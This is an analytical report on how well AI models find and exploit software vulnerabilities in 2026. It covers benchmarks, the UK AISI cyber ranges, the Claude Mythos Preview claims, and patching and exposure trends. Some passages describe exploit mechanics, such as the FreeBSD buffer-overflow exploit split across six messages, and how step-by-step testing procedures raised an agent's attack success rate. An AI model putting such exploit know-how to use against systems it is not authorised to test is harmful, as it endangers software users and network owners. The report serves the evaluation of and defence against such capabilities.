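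The correctness grades measure only the share of a system's reports that are true, because nobody knows how many flaws the system missed. An agent that reported ten real flaws and overlooked a thousand would get the top grade. The map also records the best documented result, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user gets from an ordinary model.

The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and AI agents did most of the scoring. The agents drew on more than 53,000 sources and read the 1,100 most important in full. They had to support each score with a quotation, which a script checked against the source. When two of the paper's authors scored 16 entries themselves, they agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only ten (63 per cent).

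The authors then wrote down their scoring preferences, and the agents rescored the whole map. The authors agreed with the agents on the highest level in 15 of the 16 entries. They also checked the individual dated results and agreed with the agents on the level in 90 per cent of those they kept, and on both level and correctness in 87 per cent of those where the agents had graded both. These later figures are less reassuring than they look, because the agents were by then following rules that the authors had written after seeing the disagreements. The scoring agents also ran on Claude models, and one of the highest grades went to another Claude model.

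Any single date could therefore be off by some months, but the overall order is more reliable. Even without the results that rested only on a developer's word, AI systems' ability to find flaws without help still dates from August 2025, well before the restricted models of 2026.

### False alarms and missed flaws

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026). They tested six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and two specialised ones, and judged the general models unready for serious security work.

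In the first of the two tests, each model read a function, a small unit of code, and classified it as vulnerable or harmless. The general models wrongly flagged between 15 and 46 per cent of the harmless functions. The two models with the highest false-alarm rates flagged nearly 70 per cent of all the functions, though only about half of the functions in the test were vulnerable.

False alarms at that rate would leave a human reviewer with a list of little use, because most real code is harmless. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a flaw. At its measured rates, Codex 5.3, the general model with the lowest false-alarm rate, would catch about eight of the ten but also flag about 1,530 harmless functions. The best specialised model would also catch about eight, and would flag about 970 harmless functions.

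But in this test the models could only read the code, not run anything. An agent that tried to trigger each of the 1,530 suspected flaws could rule out most of the false ones before a human saw them, though this would take computing time. The study's false alarms are therefore compatible with the high accuracy that Lbath and colleagues found, and they suggest that much of that accuracy depends on proving each flaw by triggering it.

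In the second test, the researchers built five realistic web applications containing 118 flaws and had the agents attack them from outside, without seeing the code. According to the paper's table of results, Anthropic's agent Claude Code found 17 of the flaws (14 per cent) by itself and 36 (31 per cent) with browser automation and a professional testing tool. The abstract gives lower ranges, 4 to 8 per cent and 10 to 19 per cent, which don't match the table, but the agent missed most of the flaws on either set of figures.

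Then the researchers gave Claude Code a set procedure for each type of flaw, like those professional testers follow. One procedure, for example, was to log in as two users and check whether one could see the other's data. With these procedures it found 83 of the 118 flaws, or 70 per cent. Its first score was therefore far below what it could do, and anyone with the expertise to write such procedures, including a criminal, could get the higher score. The procedures helped Gemini 3.1 Pro less. It found 48 flaws, raised 45 false alarms and tended to lose track of its task in long runs.

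Dahiya and colleagues work for the company that built the specialised models they recommend, so they have an interest in the outcome. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three runs out of five, so its results partly reflect its safeguards, and the researchers could not get permission to test Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.8. They report in the same paper that their own approach found more than 100 zero-days in open-source projects, which suggests that they are criticising general models used without guidance rather than disputing that AI can find flaws.

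Their point about coverage is still valid. A company that wants to be sure its product is safe can't rely on an agent that misses 30 per cent of the flaws, but an attacker can tolerate those misses more easily because one flaw may be enough.

### Breaking into a simulated network

Lbath and colleagues go only as far as proving that a flaw is real. An attacker still has to use the flaw to break in, find the valuable data and get access to it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies these further steps on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

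Long attacks are hard even for an agent that is good at each step. If an agent had a 95 per cent chance of getting each of 32 steps right and could not retry, it would finish only about 19 per cent of its runs. At 98 per cent per step, it would finish about 52 per cent. Real agents can retry, and real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why a modest improvement in skill can look like a sudden leap on a cyber range.

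It may also explain why GPT-5.5 did better on separate tasks than on the whole chain. It passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's short expert-level exercises, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview and 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of its first ten attempts.

| Model | Reported | Complete runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 |
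|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | May 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |

AISI reported that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

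Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons, so three completions against two is almost no evidence of which model is better. The rise from three to six is stronger evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would finish six or more runs out of ten only about one time in 20. AISI concluded from this rise that a new version of the same model can be notably more skilled even without a new product name.

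The results also depend on how many tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, the tester allows. The Decoder reports that success kept rising as the models used more tokens, and that even the best models' results had not levelled off. A low score under a small token limit may therefore understate what an attacker who lets the model run longer could do.

To track AI progress over several years, researchers estimate the length of the tasks models can handle, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, found that this length had doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, AI that can handle a one-hour task today would handle a seven-hour task in a year. METR measured software engineering, but AISI considers its own estimates for cyber tasks consistent with that pace, according to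 Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The trend is useful for planning, but it can't be used to predict when a given defence will fail.

Nobody monitored or defended the network in The Last Ones, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers had also deliberately placed vulnerabilities along a route to the goal. The 2026 scores therefore did not show whether the models could find a way into a network that someone had tried to secure.

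### A harder range falls

AISI had partly answered that question by December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The institute spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

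GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, which is slightly weaker evidence because an unfinished run might have failed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The agents began on an outside machine with a connection to the network but no password. Their task was to take over the research department's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) reports that they had only this goal and worked out the rest themselves. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. Agents also form and test hypotheses when attacking a single program, but here they did so across a whole network.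 AISI had not seen agents do this kind of research on its earlier ranges.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the test took five months to build and just over five hours to solve. That was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Even $429 is little compared with two days' wages for a skilled attacker.

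Several features of the test helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The range ran automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. An alert security team could notice a 15-hour attack while it was under way. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked the patches released from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in a router's settings let the agents pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones.

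Other features of the test may have made it harder than a real attack. The network had no careless employees to trick and no forgotten old machines, and the agents worked without a human attacker to help when they got stuck. Help Net Security also reports AISI's view that larger budgets and better supporting software could improve the results, which the institute describes as a lower bound.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He said it gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The simulation had no security team, which matters little for a company that has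 weak defences and nobody watching at night.

Despite a run of 12 successes out of 12, these models still fail at many challenges based on real systems. The testing company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 such challenges. The model solved 86 of them (38 per cent), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, up from 34 (15 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How long the skill stays exclusive

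Safeguards and restricted releases do little to control open-weight models, so it matters how far the best of these lag behind the best closed models. The lag in exploitation has been short. GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic compared the two on flaws in browser engines, and Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 developed a complete exploit in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. Both models failed in most attempts, but a failure matters little to an attacker who can try again.

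Open-weight models have looked much weaker on other tests. GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family, produced valid proofs for only 13 of the 344 flaws collected by Lee and colleagues, while GPT-5.5 managed about 200. The two tests are too different to show how much GLM improved between versions, but they show that the size of the gap depends on which models and tasks a researcher compares.

Estimates of the delay also vary with the method. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's counterpart, placed GLM 5.3 about four months behind the best American models. AISI and the research group Epoch AI estimate four to seven months. Lbath and colleagues estimated about eight months from scores on 12 security benchmarks, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 10 months.

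The same researchers get longer delays when they count from the first documented success on real software to the first with an open-weight model. For agents that find flaws without help, the delay was about ten months at C1 and almost 14 at C2. The C1 delay ended in April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed flaws that an agent running on Kimi K2.5 had reported. The C2 delay ended in October 2026, when 94.5 per cent of the reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced on one company's code proved true. An attacker could start using a model on the day of its release, but these figures include the time it takes somebody to try the model on real code and publish the outcome, so Lbath and colleagues treat them as upper limits.

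If open-weight models continue to lag by four to ten months, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, should appear between January and July 2027. The next jump in capability may be harder to copy than the last one, and a model that matches Astra on benchmarks may do worse on a range like Zero Energy. But no estimate so far suggests that network owners have several years before criminals can download a model this skilled.

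## Were the claims about Claude Mythos Preview exaggerated?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it made unusually specific claims about the software vulnerabilities the model had found and exploited. These claims became the main test of whether AI companies exaggerate their models' hacking skill. Anthropic has a commercial motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to check the claims, and by November 2026 there was enough evidence to check most of them.

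### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic announced that within a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, added that the model could also exploit such flaws.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, so most outsiders could not try it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair their own software first. It also published a 244-page model card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before done so for a model it wasn't selling.

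The most famous example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A computer sending data over the internet keeps a list of gaps, which are stretches of data that the receiver has not confirmed receiving. When a confirmation arrived, OpenBSD checked that the end of the confirmed stretch was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker could give a start about two billion positions away from any sensible value, which made the arithmetic wrap round so that OpenBSD treated one number as both too low and too high. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted entry, and crashed.

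This flaw lets a stranger crash the machine repeatedly, which is serious for a firewall, but Carlini and colleagues did not claim that it gives control of the machine. They also disclosed that they ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

A flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was more dangerous. It had gone unnoticed for 17 years, and it let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request.

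The phrase "every major operating system" covers tasks of very different difficulty. In Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. It did write exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it, in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. Those exploits are useful to an attacker who already has access, but a reader of the announcement could easily have thought the model could break into any Linux server remotely.

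### Three different feats

In most of the argument about Mythos Preview, people confuse three tasks: recognising a flaw in a given passage of code, finding it in a whole codebase, and building a working exploit. The FreeBSD flaw shows how these tasks differ.

If somebody hands you the faulty function and asks whether it is safe, you can find the flaw by subtraction. The function copies up to 400 bytes from a stranger's message into a 128-byte space whose first 32 bytes are already taken. That leaves room for 96, so up to 304 bytes can spill into memory where they don't belong.

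Finding the flaw is harder because nobody tells you where to look. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. You have to reach the right function and reject thousands of harmless ones that look a little suspicious.

Mythos Preview's exploit used the spilled bytes to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in as administrator. The instructions for this took more than 1,000 bytes, but only 200 of the spilled bytes were usable, so the model split the attack into six messages. The first five wrote pieces of the data into unused memory, and the sixth used them to change the list.

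Even so, Carlini and colleagues call this exploit relatively straightforward, because the protections that normally stop such an attack did not apply to this part of FreeBSD.

### What the small models were given

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that eight small or cheap models had spotted the same FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding flaws, so he also has a commercial interest in the answer.

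Fort gave each model only the faulty function, explained that the function handled data from the network, and asked the model to assess its security. His test therefore measured whether the models could recognize a flaw in code they were shown. He acknowledges this in his post and describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they had to find the relevant code themselves.

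A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the patched function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check on six models, three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the patched version in 12 of 18. In a large program, such false alarms would far outnumber the real finds, as would those that Dahiya and colleagues measured. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's original test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack.

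The OpenBSD flaw was harder to recognise. Only one of the eight models identified the whole chain of errors, and another described the code as robust.

Fort answered the haystack objection with a second experiment. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that gives a cheap model one file at a time, prompts it to list possible flaws and then puts each suspicion through several rounds of sceptical review. Fort tested six models on the entire 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. They found it in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about it in only one of 18 runs on the patched file. Much of the reliability thus came from the system around the model.

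Fort then ran the scanner over the whole core of FreeBSD for ten hours, and it flagged hundreds of possible flaws. He reviewed the most promising 30 or 40 with coding assistants and reported several bugs to FreeBSD, whose maintainers confirmed some of them. The models cost less than $100 for the entire project. Cheap models can therefore help find some real bugs if an expert sorts through the results.

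Fort already knew which file contained the famous flaw, so his search was not a blind repeat of Anthropic's. It may also be less dependable than his figures suggest. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both at first appeared to miss the flaw, though a second run made that result less clear.

None of Fort's models built an exploit. He asked them how they would fit 1,000 bytes of instructions into the available space, and several gave plausible answers. One model proposed a much shorter set of instructions that would have made the six messages unnecessary. But nobody ran any of these plans, so they may not work.

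Fort's results are good evidence that finding serious flaws doesn't require a secret model, but Carlini and colleagues hadn't claimed that it did. They advised defenders to start at once with models that anyone could buy, and reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier public model, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. They claimed that Mythos Preview's advance was mostly in exploiting flaws, which Fort did not test.

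### How Schneier, Marcus and Newport used the result

According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, sceptics widely cited Fort's first post as evidence that Anthropic had greatly overstated the model's abilities. Those who quoted it included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Cal Newport, whose comparison with Ford trucks appeared earlier. The post is weak support for that conclusion, because Fort himself wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree" and that he objected to how exclusive Anthropic made those capabilities seem.

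Schneier went further in May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the programme a fantastic PR move and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Establishing his claim would require running Mythos Preview and other models on the same unexamined code with the same budget, then counting the confirmed flaws. Fort's experiments did not include Mythos Preview.

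Anthropic did run such a comparison among its own models. Carlini and colleagues had the models try to crash about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of some 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, and Opus 4.6 of none. On this evidence, Mythos Preview was a little over twice as good at finding ways to crash programs, and its lead in exploiting them was much larger. The test supports Anthropic against Schneier, though only Anthropic ran it and it left out other companies' models.

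Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* gives some evidence for Schneier's view. It cites a scoreboard from the University of California, Berkeley, that ranks AISLE first in three of eight categories of AI flaw-finding, ahead of Anthropic and Google. The scoreboard uses public records, so it omits flaws the companies have found but not yet disclosed. It also compares whole systems, and AISLE's includes a year of work by security specialists.

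### The Firefox test

Anthropic's most striking number came from a test on the browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites, and Mozilla had already patched them. Anthropic then tested how often each model could turn these flaws into exploits. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the models had five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, 250 in all. To succeed, a model had to make the engine read a secret and copy it elsewhere, which code from a website should never be able to do.

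Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, or 72.4 per cent, and got partway in another 29 attempts.

Anthropic's test left out some of Firefox's defences. Firefox normally runs each website's code inside a sandbox, a barrier that stops hijacked code from reaching the rest of the computer. The test program had no sandbox, so an attacker would have needed at least one more exploit to take over a visitor's machine. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote.

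Nearly all the successful attempts also relied on the same two flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as cited in *Section 3* of the same online summary, full success fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent when the testers removed those flaws. Even then, the model got at least partway in 85.2 per cent of attempts.

The higher percentage reflects a real skill, which is picking out the two most useful flaws from a large number. For a typical flaw, though, 4.4 per cent is a much better guide to the model's chances. That is still above the 0.8 per cent that Opus 4.6 achieved with the two easiest flaws included.

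Most of the 181 successful exploits used the same two flaws, so they were not 181 different attacks. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and none of the exploits would have worked alone against an ordinary Firefox user. Schneier, usually a critic of the announcement, therefore overstated the result when he wrote in April that Mythos Preview had turned flaws it found in Firefox into "181 usable attacks".

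Mozilla's use of the model provides separate evidence about its ability to find flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it had found while testing Mythos Preview, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* reports that Mozilla credited the increase to both the models themselves and its own improved techniques for running them at scale.

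Critics noticed that Mozilla's security notice for Firefox 150 had only 41 CVE entries, only three of which named Anthropic's team. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports one outlet's guess that most of the others were minor defects or flaws that attackers could not reach. That is possible, but Mozilla often groups several memory errors under one CVE entry, so the gap between 41 entries and 271 vulnerabilities doesn't show how many were minor.

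### Where "thousands" came from

In April, nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim of thousands of serious flaws, because more than 99 per cent of them had no patch and the company was keeping the details secret. The model itself had estimated how serious most of the flaws were. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of its reports, agreeing exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and coming within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if those results held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more rated high, the next level down.

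The 89 per cent agreement is weak evidence about the less severe findings, because Anthropic sent the most severe ones to the contractors first. The sample of 198 reports was large enough that, had Anthropic picked them at random, the margin of error would have been only about four percentage points.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on a much larger sample. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real vulnerabilities, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) to be high or critical. Anthropic therefore expected the scan to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, not 6,202.

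These results support the claim that the model finds real flaws, but weaken the claim that it judges their severity well. The firms worked under contract to Anthropic, but they had to reproduce each flaw before confirming it, which leaves less room for favouritism than giving a general opinion would.

Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 per cent. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The dashboard also includes findings from other Claude models, so it no longer measures Mythos Preview alone.

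The dashboard's severity table is less favourable to Claude, whose models had rated 302 of the listed and reviewed findings as critical. The outside firms agreed about 170 of them (56 per cent), moved 110 down to high, and rated the other 22 lower still. They also raised a few other findings to critical, which brought the total to 189. The table covers only part of the findings, and none of the private code of Anthropic's partners, so it doesn't disprove the April projection of more than a thousand critical flaws. But it suggests that outside experts would agree with fewer than 600 of every thousand critical ratings by Claude.

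Software maintainers were stricter than the outside firms. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, examined the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two levels, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Anthropic attributes the difference to maintainers applying their own rules, which Claude can't see.

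Garrity also doubted that nine in ten findings were real, partly because Anthropic's list had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also marks a finding as withdrawn when it edits the details and enters it again under a new fingerprint. He also found that Anthropic's counts did not match one another, which is a stronger criticism. Schneier had written in May that there was something "fishy" about the data, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that it had counted many of its own findings twice.

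Garrity's other example was curl, where only one of five reported flaws was a real security flaw. Three were false alarms and another was a harmless bug. If 90.6 per cent of findings are real, three or more false alarms in a batch of five should occur less than once in 100 batches. But Anthropic had reported flaws to hundreds of projects, so a few bad batches are likely, and people are more likely to write about those than about the accurate ones.

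Patches take time to arrive, but they are hard to dispute as evidence of a flaw because maintainers rarely fix something that isn't broken. In April, Garrity could attribute only one CVE record to Project Glasswing, according to the security magazine CSO. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By November it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches, and its findings had received 230 CVE records. The patches that a reader of Schneier's blog had looked for in April did arrive, but most of the reported flaws still had no known patch seven months after the announcement.

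### Which claims held up

| Claim from April 2026 | Evidence by November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD | OpenBSD patched it; an attacker could use it to crash machines | Held |
| It found and exploited a flaw giving full control of FreeBSD servers | The flaw has a public CVE record, and Anthropic explained the exploit step by step | Held |
| It found thousands of high or critical flaws | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 by May; the rest is projection | Likely, but not fully confirmed |
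| More than a thousand of the flaws are critical | Outside firms rated 189 of the listed findings critical | Probably overstated |
| It exploited Firefox flaws 181 times | True of a test without a sandbox, mostly using two flaws | Accurate, but easy to misread |
| It exploited flaws in every major operating system and browser | Public records cover FreeBSD and Linux but no browser exploit | Partly unchecked |

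Of the claims still unchecked, the browser claim matters most. Carlini and colleagues described an exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the browser's sandbox, which would answer the main objection to the Firefox test. They also described a web page that could take over the computer of anyone who visited it, though Anthropic's staff had worked with the model to build it. In April, Carlini and colleagues published only hashes of two browser exploits and promised to release the matching documents once the disclosure process was complete. They acknowledge in a footnote to the post that, until then, the hashes don't show that the underlying files contain anything.

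Outsiders cannot check most partners' results either, because those partners have not published a list of the flaws they found. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, said it had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce.

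There is also little evidence for the claim that the model lets beginners do the work of experts. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning. They did not report how many engineers tried this, how many failed to get a working exploit, or which programs the engineers chose.

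## Does finding more flaws help attackers or defenders?

An AI agent that can find the flaw in a video recorder helps both the recorder's maker and an attacker. The misuse argument holds only if the attacker gains more from the agent than the maker does, and for long enough to matter.

A software maker can search its code for flaws before any attacker has a copy to examine, so defenders can act first. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, posted on his blog the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bruce Schneier adds that a patch denies a flaw to attackers forever. Defenders can also share what they find, so one discovery protects everyone who runs the same software. And they can eliminate whole types of flaw. Android's developers have been writing new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent most of the errors that let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. Lbath and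 colleagues report that such errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. Of the 15 defences they graded, memory-safe languages had the strongest evidence.

Attackers have different advantages. They may need only one flaw, while a defender has to close every route. Defenders also have to wait for people to install a patch, and one exploit works on every machine that still runs the old software. Schneier points out that much of the software in cameras, pipelines and power grids has no security team to update it, and that some of it can't be patched. He also doubts that AI will fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch, unlike an exploit, has to leave the rest of the program working.

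### Few flaws or many

Fixing flaws hurts attackers more when few flaws are left. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, all equally easy to find, and its maker finds and fixes 18. An attacker who had independently found one of the original 20 has a 10 per cent chance that it is still unfixed. An attacker who had found five has about a 45 per cent chance that at least one is. If the program had 2,000 flaws and the maker fixed 18, an attacker who had found just one would have a more than 99 per cent chance that it was still unfixed, so the repairs would barely hinder attackers.

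Researchers disagreed about whether finding more flaws helps attackers or defenders even before people used AI to look for them. According to Lbath and colleagues, one study of mature software found no clear evidence that flaws were running out, while another found that they became rarer in OpenBSD after years of careful review.

Researchers at Talos, the security research unit of the networking company Cisco, expect AI to use up the supply of flaws to find. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports their view that AI models have so far found known types of flaw in old code but no new types. They compare this with format string flaws, a type that emerged in 2000. Discoveries of these flaws rose until 2005 and then declined.

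The supply of undiscovered flaws had not visibly shrunk by October 2026. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, people were reporting severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. This surge fits a very large stock of old flaws, but it also fits a limited stock that AI is quickly using up. Outside the Linux kernel, the researchers could date the code for only 2 to 3 per cent of records.

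It also matters whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. By one older estimate, others rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of secretly held zero-days each year, so fixing a flaw would rarely remove one that an attacker was holding. Rediscovery may be becoming more common. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. If similar AI models tend to find the same flaws first, each patch removes a flaw that an attacker would probably have found, but keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready becomes riskier. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with AI as already public.

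### Why faster exploits hurt fast patchers most

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which helps them build an exploit. An organisation is exposed from the moment somebody has a working exploit until it installs the patch. If attackers need five days to build an exploit from a patch, an organisation that installs the patch after seven days is exposed for two days. If they need only six hours, it is exposed for almost seven days.

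| Time taken to install the patch | Exposure if the exploit takes 5 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | None | 2.75 days |
| 7 days | 2 days | 6.75 days |
| 14 days | 9 days | 13.75 days |
| 180 days | 175 days | 179.75 days |

The last three organisations each gain 4.75 days of exposure. This more than triples the exposure of the one that patches in a week, but adds less than 3 per cent for the one that takes 180 days. The organisation that patches in 3 days is no longer safe. Faster exploits therefore increase exposure proportionally most for fast patchers, although slow patchers remain far more exposed. Even against a six-hour exploit, an organisation that cuts its patching delay from 180 days to 7 removes 173 days of exposure.

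In practice, patching delays vary widely. According to Microsoft figures in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, the median delay is about two weeks for Windows workstations and more than a month for Windows servers, while network appliances such as firewalls sometimes take over a year. Some devices never get a patch. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) describes a supermarket refrigeration controller whose maker stopped issuing patches in March. When the security firm VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, the firm's decoy machines recorded an attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in a US government database.

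In tests, AI has already produced exploits within hours. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did this for browser engines, starting from public patches, and that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) cites an estimate that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, and an extrapolation that it will reach a minute in 2027. Dick O'Brien of Symantec, which sells security software, rightly says that nobody can patch in a minute. He advises organisations to plan for successful break-ins, for example by limiting what each account and program may do.

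The table leaves out zero-days, flaws that attackers find first. Even users who install patches immediately are exposed until a patch exists.

### More flaws, but no faster repair

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 from the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical in severity rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026.

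Some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities and attacks, more organisations can now issue CVE records, which raises the count. That can't explain the whole increase, because records rose at about two thirds of the largest issuers and for every type of flaw. Hinton reports that Talos counted 1,415 Microsoft flaws in October, up from about 100 per month before June. Fewer than 3 per cent of the year's records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool.

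One pattern in the vulnerability records favours defenders. The number of records that software makers issued for their own products rose 2.8 times, while the number from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI so far.

Software makers' repair times barely changed. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports to software makers, gives them 120 days to respond, and publishes the dates of each report and fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, the median time to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. This suggests that makers handled ordinary reports at their usual pace while receiving reports of many more flaws. The sample offers little evidence about how they handle AI's reports, because none of its notices credits an AI system. The most recent quarter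 had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but it included only 28 fixed flaws.

According to Chrome's public records, its developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws reported by AI, compared with 36 to 45 days for all outside reports in 2026.

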